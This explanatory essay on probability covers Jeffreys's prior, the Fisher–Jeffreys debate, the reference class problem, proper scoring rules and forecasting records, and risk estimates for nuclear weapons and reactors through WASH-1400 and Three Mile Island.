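Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule that gives the same prior on every scale. He measured the distance between two values of θ by how differently they predict the data. Improvement rates of 50% and 51% are hard to tell apart, but a drug with a 2% rate works twice as often as one with a 1% rate. Jeffreys's prior gives more probability to a stretch of the scale if the predictions change more across it.

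For a proportion, we can derive the prior from a single patient. The logarithm of the likelihood is log θ if the patient improves and log(1−θ) if not. Its slope shows how quickly the prediction changes with θ, and is 1/θ in the first case and −1/(1−θ) in the second. These cases have probabilities θ and 1−θ, so the average squared slope is

I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1−θ) × 1/(1−θ)² = 1/(θ(1−θ)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information. Jeffreys's prior is proportional to its square root, 1/√(θ(1−θ)), which is the Beta(½,½) distribution. It gives a probability of about 20% to rates below 10% and another 20% or so to rates above 90%, about twice what a uniform prior gives each range.

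If we switch from θ to another scale φ, every slope is multiplied by dθ/dφ, and so is the square root of the information. A probability density is multiplied by the same factor, so we get the same prior whether we apply the rule to φ directly or apply it to θ and convert the result. For Fisher's angle, √I is 2/cos φ and dθ/dφ is (cos φ)/2, so their product is 1. Jeffreys's prior is therefore uniform on the scale that Fisher had used against Bayes, and in the drug trial it gives the 0.961 we found earlier for the angle.

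*Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) describes one of the rule's problems, which Jeffreys noticed himself. Suppose we weigh 100 objects twice each to find out how much the scale's readings vary. If we apply the rule to all the unknown weights and the variance together, our estimate of the variance is on average about half the true value, and weighing more objects doesn't help. Jeffreys abandoned the rule in such cases and used a different prior.

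Lindley, a former student of Jeffreys, points out in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010) that Jeffreys's rule also makes the prior depend on the experiment. If the researchers in the drug trial plan to stop at the third failure, they will treat 3/(1−θ) patients on average. The information is multiplied by that number, so the prior becomes proportional to 1/((1−θ)√θ). After nine improvements and three failures, the probability that the rate exceeds one half is then 0.975 instead of 0.961. A Bayesian who uses the rule therefore violates the likelihood principle.

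### Fisher against Jeffreys

Fisher and Jeffreys argued in print from 1932 to 1934. The argument began with how probable it is that, when someone takes three readings with an instrument of unknown accuracy, the third will lie between the first two. Jeffreys said one third, because each reading is equally likely to be the middle one. He used this to defend a prior for the standard deviation σ proportional to 1/σ, which makes the answer one third however far apart the first two readings are.

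Fisher replied that the gap between the first two readings must matter. Suppose a scale's readings have a standard deviation of 1 gram. The third reading will fall between the first two about 4% of the time if they are 0.05 grams either side of the true weight, and about 95% of the time if they are 2 grams either side. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Interpreting Probability*, David Howie's history of the dispute, both men were right. Fisher took the two readings and the model as fixed, while Jeffreys meant the probability before anyone has taken a reading. Jeffreys could add that someone who doesn't know the scale's accuracy can't tell whether a gap is wide or narrow.

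Fisher and Jeffreys also meant different things by a prior. Fisher thought it had to describe frequencies in a "super-population" from which the true value had come, so to him Jeffreys seemed to be inventing facts about that population. In *Probability, statistics, and the theory of errors* (1933), Jeffreys protested that by probability he meant "probability and not frequency". His prior expressed only that he did not know the value of σ. In 1935 he was still asking where Fisher had got the super-population from. Aldrich recounts that Fisher pointed to Bayes's table, where an earlier throw of a ball fixes the unknown probability.

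Jeffreys thought Fisher didn't realise that his own methods were incomplete. Infinitely many laws can fit any set of data exactly, so maximum likelihood can't choose between them unless we already favour simpler laws. Fisher thought science had no use for a probability that measures only someone's state of mind, and that Jeffreys had overlooked this. In *Fisher, Jeffreys, and the Nature of Probability*, Lane (1980) concludes that Fisher rejected some parts of the Bayesian theory and did not understand others, and that he later moved closer to some of Jeffreys's ideas.

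Their work partly explains the misunderstanding. Fisher worked at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station, and could rely on controlled experiments and assume that his data came from one population. Jeffreys had sparse and often unreliable data from several sources, and was unsure of the model as well as the numbers in it. Howie concludes that neither man was in error. That is fair to their methods, but they couldn't both be right about whether a hypothesis can have a probability. Alexander Craig Aitken, in a *Referee's report* (1937) on a later paper by Jeffreys, declined to judge it because he felt "incapacitated from believing in prior probability distributions of parameters".

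Jeffreys was more candid about the principle of indifference in private. In another comment on the paper by Robert and colleagues, Senn (2009) quotes a March 1934 letter in which Jeffreys told Fisher that the principle can never make a general law such as "all crows are black" reasonably probable. Broad had shown why in 1918. If there are a million crows and every possible number of black ones is initially equally probable, then seeing 1,000 crows, all black, raises the law's probability to only 1,001 in 1,000,001, or about 0.1%.

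Jeffreys solved this by giving the law a lump of prior probability. If we give 1/4 to "all crows are black", 1/4 to "no crows are black" and spread the rest evenly, the same 1,000 crows raise the law's probability to 99.8%. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces the idea to papers by Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch between 1919 and 1923. Senn calls it "a touch of genius", but he also notes that Jeffreys chose the prior because it led to a conclusion he already believed, that scientists can establish laws from experience.

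### Using what people already know

A rule like Jeffreys's gives every analyst the same prior, but it leaves out whatever they know about the subject. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought that scientists almost always know something. In a 1932 paper that Etz and Wagenmakers discuss, he considered two genes in a primrose with twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size. Two genes picked at random will be on different chromosomes 11 times in 12, and the plant's offspring will then show a new combination of the two traits half the time. If the genes are on the same chromosome, the proportion could be anything up to a half. Haldane supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings showed a new combination. That result would lower the probability that the genes were on different chromosomes from 92% to 2.8%. Most of Haldane's prior came from biology. Statisticians can also sometimes estimate a prior from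 data on similar cases.

When there is less information, a prior may express one person's judgement. A sceptical doctor who believes that few new drugs move the improvement rate far from 50% could use a Beta(10,10) prior, proportional to θ⁹(1−θ)⁹, which gives a 95% probability that the rate is between 0.29 and 0.71. Someone who started with a uniform prior would hold the same view after seeing nine of eighteen patients improve. When nine of twelve patients improve in the trial, the doctor's posterior is proportional to θ¹⁸(1−θ)¹², and her probability that the rate exceeds 50% is 0.86, compared with 0.95 for a colleague with a uniform prior.

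The table adds Jeffreys's prior and one that Haldane proposed for rare events, proportional to 1/(θ(1−θ)). The estimates are posterior averages.

| Prior | Estimate after 9 of 12 | Probability that the rate exceeds 50% | Estimate after 900 of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 0.750 | 0.967 | 0.750 |
| Jeffreys | 0.731 | 0.961 | 0.750 |
| Uniform | 0.714 | 0.954 | 0.750 |
| Sceptical | 0.594 | 0.859 | 0.746 |

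The rule-based priors give similar answers even with twelve patients. Jeffreys wrote that an ordinary change of prior makes about as much difference as one extra observation, and the first three rows support this. But Haldane's prior is dangerous in very small samples. If the only patient observed so far had improved, someone using it would be certain that every patient will improve.

With 1,200 patients, the sceptic and her colleague are both practically certain that the rate exceeds 50%. Her 95% credible interval is 72.1% to 77.0%, and his is 72.5% to 77.4%. They still disagree about finer questions, such as whether the rate exceeds 75%. She thinks the probability of that is 37%, and he thinks it is 49%.

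Readers can reproduce a rule-based result without knowing who did the analysis, whereas they may not share the doctor's scepticism. But the rule gives a 20% probability to an improvement rate above 90%, which is hard to defend when experience suggests that such drugs are rare. In *The anti-Bayesian moment and its passing*, Gelman and Robert (2012) recall that the first two editions of the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* avoided prior information as far as possible, and say that experience has since moved them towards stronger priors.

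### When opinions merge

In his 1954 book, Savage used a theorem to support his claim that evidence usually brings people closer to agreement. Suppose there is a finite list of hypotheses, one of them true, and two people both give the true one a prior above zero. Suppose also that the observations are independent and that no two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to them. Then, with probability 1, both people's credence in the true hypothesis will approach 1 as the data accumulate.

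Suppose a drug's improvement rate is either 50% or 75%. Ann gives the 75% rate a prior probability of 1%, and Bob gives it 99%. Each improvement multiplies the odds on the 75% rate by 1.5, and each failure halves them. After nine of twelve patients improve, Ann's credence in the 75% rate is 5% and Bob's is 99.8%. After 75 of 100 improve, Ann's is 99.98% and Bob's is even higher.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962 that does not require independent observations or a list of hypotheses. If neither person gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible, both must be certain that their predictions of all future observations will eventually become as close to each other as we like. The condition matters because someone who is certain that no drug can have a rate above 50% will conclude from 900 improvements in 1,200 patients that the rate is just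 below 50%.

The theorem guarantees agreement about future observations, but not always about their cause. Suppose Ann thinks a drug cures 75% of patients, and Bob thinks the drug is useless but the nurses' attention cures 75%. Every patient gets both the drug and the attention. Ann gives her explanation a probability of 0.9, and Bob gives it 0.2. Both explanations predict the same results, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every patient, and after a million patients Ann and Bob still hold 0.9 and 0.2. They would start to agree if some patients received the attention without the drug.

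The theorems also don't specify how much data is needed. If the event in question happens rarely or only once, Ann and Bob may never see enough to agree.

### Precognition

In 2011 the Cornell psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with over 1,000 participants, that seemed to show people responding to events that had not yet happened. In one, 100 students repeatedly guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the picture's position only after each guess. The students were right 53.1% of the time when the picture was erotic and 49.8% of the time otherwise. The p-value for the erotic pictures was 0.01, and eight of the nine experiments were significant at the one-sided 5% level.

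Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and three colleagues replied that psychologists should change how they analyse data. They computed Bayes factors for ten of Bem's tests, using a standard prior for the size of any effect. Only one test gave substantial evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and the other six gave very little evidence either way. They also argued that such an implausible claim needs much stronger evidence than an ordinary one, and that Bem had mixed exploring his data with testing hypotheses.

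In reply, Bem and the statisticians Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson objected that, if precognition exists, the standard prior gave a 57% probability to effects larger than 0.8 standard deviations, although psychologists seldom find effects that large. With a prior concentrated on smaller effects, the nine experiments together favoured precognition by more than 13,000 to 1.

Bem and his co-authors had a good point about effect sizes, since nobody who believed in precognition would expect it to be so strong. We can use the Jeffreys–Lindley formula to check how much this matters in the curtain experiment, where the test statistic was 2.51. If the prior for the effect has a standard deviation of 1, the Bayes factor is about 2 in favour of precognition. With a standard deviation of 0.3, close to what Bem's group proposed, it is about 5. Neither factor would persuade someone who began with odds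 of a million to one against precognition.

Even 13,000 to 1 against chance need not persuade her that precognition is real, because an unnoticed flaw in the experiments could also explain the results. Suppose she gives precognition a prior of one in a million and such a flaw a prior of one in a hundred, and both predict Bem's results equally well. Those odds would leave her more than 99% sure of a flaw, with a credence in precognition of about one in 10,000. She faces the same problem as Ann and Bob, and only different experiments can separate the two explanations. In 2012 Jeff Galak and colleagues reported seven further experiments with 3,289 participants and found no effect. Bem and others later pooled 90 experiments and still reported an effect.

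### Judgement on both sides

Frequentist methods also depend on judgement, even though they do not use priors. Gelman and Robert complain that critics object to the prior but uncritically accept the likelihood, which also depends on assumptions. Fisher accepted that scientists must use judgement to choose a model, though he thought his methods were objective once they had chosen one. Rovetta adds that the decision to keep using a model depends on the analyst's competence and values.

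Analysts also choose the test and the threshold. In the drug trial, a two-sided test would raise the p-value to 0.146. Bem's results met psychology's usual 5% threshold, but particle physicists generally claim a discovery only when the p-value is below about one in 3.5 million. A frequentist who wants a stricter threshold for precognition than for a new teaching method is allowing for precognition's implausibility without writing down a prior.

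The choice of model can matter more than the prior, and more data may not correct a wrong model. Suppose the 1,200 patients came from twelve clinics with 100 patients each. If patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, with a correlation of just 0.05, the trial is about as informative as one with 200 independent patients. The 95% interval for the improvement rate widens from roughly 0.73–0.77 to 0.69–0.81, so both Bayesians and frequentists who assume independence would get an interval that is too narrow. By comparison, replacing the uniform prior with the sceptical one moved the estimate by only 0.004.

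A frequentist can reply that researchers may be able to detect a bad model from the data. With twelve clinics, they can see whether results vary between clinics more than chance would explain. They have no similar check on a prior for θ, because the drug has only one improvement rate. This is a good reply for a large trial, but with twelve patients at one clinic, researchers have little chance of checking either assumption.

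## Whether a single event can have a probability

The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises, who published a strict frequentist theory in 1919, held that a single event, such as one man's death in the coming year, has no probability.

In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 address to American statisticians, von Mises defined probability only within a "collective", an endless sequence of observations that meets two conditions. First, the share of each result must approach a fixed value, such as 1/6 for each face of a fair die. Second, that value must stay the same if we keep only some of the observations, choosing each one without looking at its result. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails fails the second condition, because keeping every other toss leaves only heads or only tails. Roulette meets it, so betting only after a run of reds doesn't improve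 a gambler's chances.

Von Mises defended his theory's use of infinite sequences, which do not exist in reality, by pointing out that geometry uses infinite lines even though every real line is finite. He refused to apply the theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth. People may call one answer more probable, but that is an everyday use of the word, like using "energy" without meaning the quantity that physicists measure.

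Yap's *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now* recounts von Mises's example of Mr X, a forty-year-old man with life insurance. Among men who had passed a full medical examination and paid the normal premium, the proportion who died in their forty-first year was 0.011. Von Mises accepted this figure as an estimate of a probability for the whole class, but he thought it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr X had a 0.011 probability of dying in the next year. One of his reasons was that Mr X also belongs to other classes, which may have quite different death rates.

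Broad (1937) objected that if probability means a frequency in a long sequence, asking for one man's probability is meaningless even if he belongs to only one class. The variety of classes is instead a problem for people who do want to give him a number, because they have to decide which class to take it from.

### Mr X's many risks

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of similar cases whose frequency we apply to a single case. Suppose an insurer has followed 100,000 forty-year-old men for a year, and Mr X is married, smokes and climbs mountains.

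| Class | Men | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the men | 100,000 | 1,100 | 1.1% |
| Married men | 60,000 | 480 | 0.8% |
| Smokers | 20,000 | 440 | 2.2% |
| Married smokers | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |
| Married smokers who climb | 12 | 1 | 8.3% |

Mr X belongs to all five classes, and the highest rate is about ten times the lowest. The insurer also had to count the married smokers separately to learn their death rate, because the totals for all the men, for married men and for smokers were consistent with anywhere from 0 to 440 deaths among married smokers.

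Venn described the same difficulty with invented figures. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption. We cannot tell from either figure whether a consumptive Englishman should go. Where one class lies inside another, Venn advised narrowing the class until the loss of cases outweighs the gain in similarity. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. By that rule, we would probably give Mr X a risk of 1.5%, because the climbers' death rate is based on one death among twelve people and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 38%. But reliability is a matter of degree, so two sensible people could choose different classes.

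Von Mises denied that narrowing the reference class could ever lead to Mr X's own probability, because "we shall be left finally with this individual alone". The blog post *von Mises* (2014), which quotes this remark, objects that a class with only one actual member still has a definition that other people could meet. It argues that in practice we stop narrowing only because we run out of data. The point about definitions is fair, but nobody can observe these merely possible people, so a frequency among them is no easier to check than a credence.

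An insurer can tolerate some ambiguity, because it cares about the total number of deaths. If it charges every man £1,100 for £100,000 of cover, it will break even on the whole group before expenses. But 660 of the 80,000 non-smokers died, so a rival that asks about smoking can offer them the same cover for £825. The first insurer will then keep mostly smokers and lose money on them.

Frequentists who never give an individual a probability still have to choose a set of repetitions, because an error rate is a frequency within such a set. In Cox's example of the two instruments, they could count all measurements or only those made with the imprecise instrument. An average over both instruments ignores which one was used, just as the insurer ignores whether a customer smokes.

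A Bayesian can treat a probability about Mr X as a credence rather than a frequency. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller recommended interpreting the probabilities that doctors give individual patients in this way. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller's proposal does not solve the real problem, which is deciding which objective considerations matter.

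Devanesan seems right. Suppose a Bayesian expects climbers to resemble other married smokers, and gives this expectation as much weight as records of 200 climbers. At a death rate of 1.5%, those records would include three deaths, so after seeing the twelve climbers, one of whom died, she estimates the rate at (3 + 1)/(200 + 12), or 1.9%. If she gives the expectation the weight of only 20 records, her estimate is 4.1%. She can use both classes instead of picking one, but she has to judge how much climbers are likely to differ from other married smokers.

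The problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can then reduce it efficiently, although they can't solve it for one individual. Suppose one computer model gives each of 10,000 patients a 5% risk of a stroke, and another gives each a 15% risk. If 1,000 of the patients have strokes, both models are wrong about the group, and a hospital can correct them. But the hospital still can't tell whether 10% is the right figure for a particular patient.

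### A fire at a recycling centre

English judges have distinguished between past and future events. In April 2005 a fire broke out at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes. The trial judge narrowed the possible causes to a cigarette end dropped by Michael Nulty, an electrician working there, and a spark from an old cable that somebody had left live. He thought neither was likely in itself, but he considered the cable much less likely than the cigarette, so he held Nulty responsible. The council's barrister defended this reasoning by arguing that if there are only two possible causes, the more likely one must have a probability above 50%.

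On appeal, Lord Justice Toulson (2013), in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council*, called this approach "intrinsically unsound". He accepted percentages for future events but wrote that nobody can "properly say that there is a 25 per cent chance" of a past event, because it either happened or didn't. In his view, a court should instead ask whether the case for believing it happened is stronger than the case for not believing it. Toulson found the evidence against Nulty compelling and dismissed the appeal.

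Toulson's reasoning resembles Neyman's view that an interval has no probability once we have calculated it. But Neyman was discussing a procedure with a known success rate, and many future events involve no such procedure. Von Mises would have assigned no probability to a single fire, whether past or future. A Bayesian would assign one to either, since she may be equally ignorant of both. Understanding Uncertainty's *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)*, by a Cambridge teacher of Bayesian statistics, gave the example of the Duchess of Cambridge's unborn baby. By Toulson's standard, nobody in court could say how probable it was that the baby was a girl, because its sex was already fixed.

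A Bayesian can also defend much of the trial judge's reasoning. Suppose that on an afternoon like that one, the probability of a fire from a cigarette was 1 in 10,000, and from the cable 1 in 200,000. Both are tiny, but once we know there was a fire, the cigarette is 20 times as probable a cause as the cable. If nothing else could have started the fire, the probability that the cigarette did is about 95%.

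The last condition is the weak point. Toulson discussed the earlier case of the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in calm seas. The trial judge rejected the insurers' explanation and felt forced to conclude that the ship had hit a submarine, though he thought this very improbable. The House of Lords held that he should have found the owners' case unproved. A Bayesian can reach a similar result by reserving some probability for unidentified causes, but will struggle to say how much.

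A commenter on the Cambridge post saw another danger in deciding cases by percentages. If insurers are right in most disputed claims, a judge could rule for an insurer without hearing any more evidence. The judge would be choosing "disputed claims" as the reference class and ignoring everything particular to the case.

### How to score a forecaster

De Finetti was right that one day's weather can't refute a 70% forecast. But people can check a forecaster's record over hundreds of forecasts without agreeing on what a probability is.

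In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts. In its simplest form, the Brier score is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating her real credence. Suppose her credence is q and she states p. Her expected score is

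q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so she should state q.

Some natural-looking scores don't have this property. Suppose the score were the plain distance between p and x, and her credence were 0.7. She would expect a score of 0.42 if she said 70%, but only 0.30 if she claimed to be certain, so she would do better by exaggerating.

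The logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes misplaced confidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who had called the event impossible would have an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

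Suppose Clara and Dan forecast the same five events, two of which happen.

| Event | Happened? | Clara said | Dan said | Brier: Clara | Brier: Dan | Log: Clara | Log: Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| B | No | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| C | Yes | 70% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| D | No | 20% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
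| E | No | 10% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Average | | | | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

Clara wins on both scores, although Dan is perfectly calibrated on these events. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Dan said 40% every time, and 40% of the events happened, but his forecasts didn't distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't. Clara gave both of the events that happened a higher probability than any of the others. The Brier score rewards forecasters for making this distinction as well as for calibration.

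Five events are too few to judge anyone's calibration, though. Even with 100 independent forecasts of 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect anything from about 61 to 79 of the events to happen.

### Rain, politics and tournaments

Weather forecasters have plenty of experience in assigning probabilities to single events. The US National Weather Service began giving the public probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965. In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler compared thousands of such forecasts from Chicago with the weather that followed. Each forecast covered a twelve-hour period in the next day or two. When the forecasters said 30%, it rained about 30% of the time, and most of their other probabilities were similarly accurate. Murphy and Winkler also asked forecasters for temperature ranges that had a 50% chance of being right, and about half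 of the ranges were right.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found much weaker results in politics. From the 1980s until 2003, he collected over 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or gave advice on political and economic trends professionally. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reported that the average expert did roughly as well as someone who gave each answer the same probability. Simple rules that extended recent trends did better. The experts' accuracy was highest for the following year and fell to about the level of chance three to five years ahead.

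Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues then led the Good Judgment Project, one of five teams in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for about 500 questions on topics like elections, wars and exchange rates, and could revise them as news arrived. Most questions closed within a year, many within a few months. According to Tetlock, the project beat the agency's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which the agency dropped the other teams.

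Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top 2% the following year, which could hardly have happened by luck. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers' forecasts 100 days ahead. About an hour of training in probability made ordinary volunteers roughly 10% more accurate. So the tournament gives good evidence that some people have a lasting skill at such questions, and that others can learn a little of it.

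There is far less evidence about longer periods. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published an analysis of forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions were about things that change slowly, which gave the forecasters a better chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. That result counts against the view that nobody can forecast decades ahead, but it covers only two topics.

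Language models also make forecasts now. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, runs ForecastBench, which tests models on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. In October 2025 it reported Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Assuming a linear trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The scores come mostly from questions that closed within months, so they are weak evidence of how well either group makes long-range forecasts.

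### Rare and distant events

If a forecaster has a long and accurate record, people have good reason to rely on her next forecast of the same kind. A frequentist can accept this reason, because the record is a frequency. But people still have to decide which forecasts count as the same kind, so the reference class problem arises for forecasts as it did for insured men.

A forecaster's record on common events reveals little about her skill at judging small probabilities. If she says 1% when an event's probability is 0.1%, her tenfold mistake adds only 0.000081 to her expected Brier score, by the formula above. Saying 60% when the probability is 50% adds 0.01, over 100 times as much. The logarithmic score is better here, since its expected penalty for the first mistake is about a third of that for the second, but detecting the difference still takes many events. If 100 independent events each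 have a probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none will happen. A forecaster who had wrongly said 0.1% each time would then score better than one who had correctly said 1%.

Forecasters of distant events also have little chance to learn from their mistakes. A weather forecaster finds out within two days whether it rained, while someone who forecasts 50 years ahead may never find out. Engineers who estimate the risk of a reactor accident can at least use records of how often pumps and valves fail. Someone forecasting an unprecedented political or technological disaster may have no comparable records.

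Suppose a superforecaster gives a 1% probability to an unprecedented kind of disaster happening by 2100. Her forecast belongs to the class of forecasts by superforecasters, which have an excellent track record over periods of up to a year. It also belongs to the class of forecasts about unprecedented disasters many decades ahead, which have almost no track record.

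## Probabilities for disasters that had not yet happened

Governments have often had to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. By 1958 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, and none had exploded by accident. Iklé (1958) assessed the danger in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, written for RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. The psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky helped with the assessment.

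The observed frequency of accidental detonations was zero, which is consistent with any sufficiently small risk. Suppose crews had moved or serviced weapons 10,000 times without a detonation. Even if the risk each time were 3 in 10,000, there would be a 5% chance of such a record, so a frequentist could say with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 3 in 10,000. A Bayesian can also calculate the probability of at least one detonation in the next 10,000 operations, which is 50% with a uniform prior and 29% with Jeffreys's prior. These priors gave almost the same answer in the drug trial, but the choice between them matters much more when the event has never happened.

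But bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed, and in some crashes a bomb's conventional explosives had gone off without causing a nuclear explosion. Analysts could therefore divide the problem in two. They could count how often such accidents happened, and engineers could test components to study the probability that an accident would cause a nuclear explosion. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how American weapons designers still combine tests, models and safety features to keep that probability low.

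Iklé proposed locks on the weapons and more sensors to stop a warhead from firing in the wrong conditions. These precautions made sense whether the annual risk was one in a thousand or one in a million. An Army study from the 1950s relied much more on exact numbers. According to Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, it accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb, on the principle that accidental detonations should kill about as many Americans as natural disasters do. Nobody could have shown from experience that the arsenal met the hydrogen bomb limit. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A weapons laboratory concluded that one of them was virtually "armed" when it hit the ground, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*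 (2014).

### Multiplying along an event tree

Reactor engineers divided their problem into many more parts. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the risk of a major accident. His team's *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, took three years and cost $3 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, published it in 1975. No commercial reactor of the kind the team studied had suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts.

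The team used event trees, which start with a fault and branch at each point where a safety system could work or fail. Suppose a large pipe breaks in one reactor in a thousand each year. Two emergency pumps should then start, and either can cool the core alone. Each fails one time in a hundred. If both fail, the core melts, and there is a one in ten chance that the containment building leaks.

| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per year |
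|---|---|---|
| At least one pump works | 1/1,000 × 9,999/10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The core melts, but the building holds | 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 9/10 | about 1 in 11 million |
| The core melts and the building leaks | 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 | 1 in 100 million |

A frequency of 1 in 100 million is too low to observe in practice, but engineers could test individual parts, such as pumps. Where they had no record for a whole system, they used a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. They then calculated the probability of the failure from the probabilities of those faults. Some later estimates of the risk from AI similarly multiply the probabilities of a series of steps.

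Each probability in an event tree must be conditional on everything that has already happened. The table treats the pumps as independent, but one power cut could stop both, which engineers call a common cause failure. Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that always disables the other too. Both pumps then fail about 1.08 times in a thousand, and a core melt is nearly 11 times as frequent as in the table.

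WASH-1400 estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and said this could be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction. Its executive summary estimated that, with 100 reactors operating in the United States, a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed the same number.

### What the Lewis review found

Critics attacked these figures, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers, some of whom had already criticised or defended the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the core melt estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that a factor of 5 understated the uncertainty, but could not say by how much.

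Their worst example was an estimate of the probability that three adjacent control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so if the rods are independent, all three fail once in a trillion. If instead each failure of one rod has a 1% chance of involving all three, the probability is one in a million. Rasmussen's team treated these figures as lower and upper limits and took the square root of their product, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two limits is about one in two million, 500 times as high.

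Better evidence came from a near miss at a working reactor in Germany, where operators found during a test that the shutdown system was out of order. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 years of reactor operation. With monthly tests, a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the probability that the system is broken when needed is about 1/659 × 2/52, or 6 in 100,000. That was four to five times the figure in WASH-1400.

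Lewis and colleagues accepted the use of engineers' opinions as probabilities. They pointed out that racetrack odds are also opinions and match the results remarkably well over many races. The engineers in Rasmussen's study had estimated the probabilities of individual steps leading to a core melt, often steps they knew from experience, rather than guessing the overall probability. Lewis's group expected serious errors only where there was no experience at all, as with a burst reactor vessel. Where the data were poor, they preferred upper and lower limits to a single figure.

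That defence works only if the errors in the steps are not all in the same direction. Suppose an accident requires ten failures, and engineers estimate each at half its true probability. The product of their estimates will be about 1,000 times too low. If each estimate is instead equally likely to be double or half the true value, independently of the others, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 9.

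The study overestimated risk in some ways and underestimated it in others. Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American campaign group, objects that such assessments assume far fewer mistakes by workers than experience shows. But workers also rescue plants in ways nobody planned, as they did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Lewis and colleagues called the failure to allow for this a major source of overestimation. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. Even analysts who thought Rasmussen had overstated the risk therefore agreed that he had claimed too much precision.

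### Three Mile Island

The NRC disavowed the executive summary in January 1979. It said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable, according to a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held.

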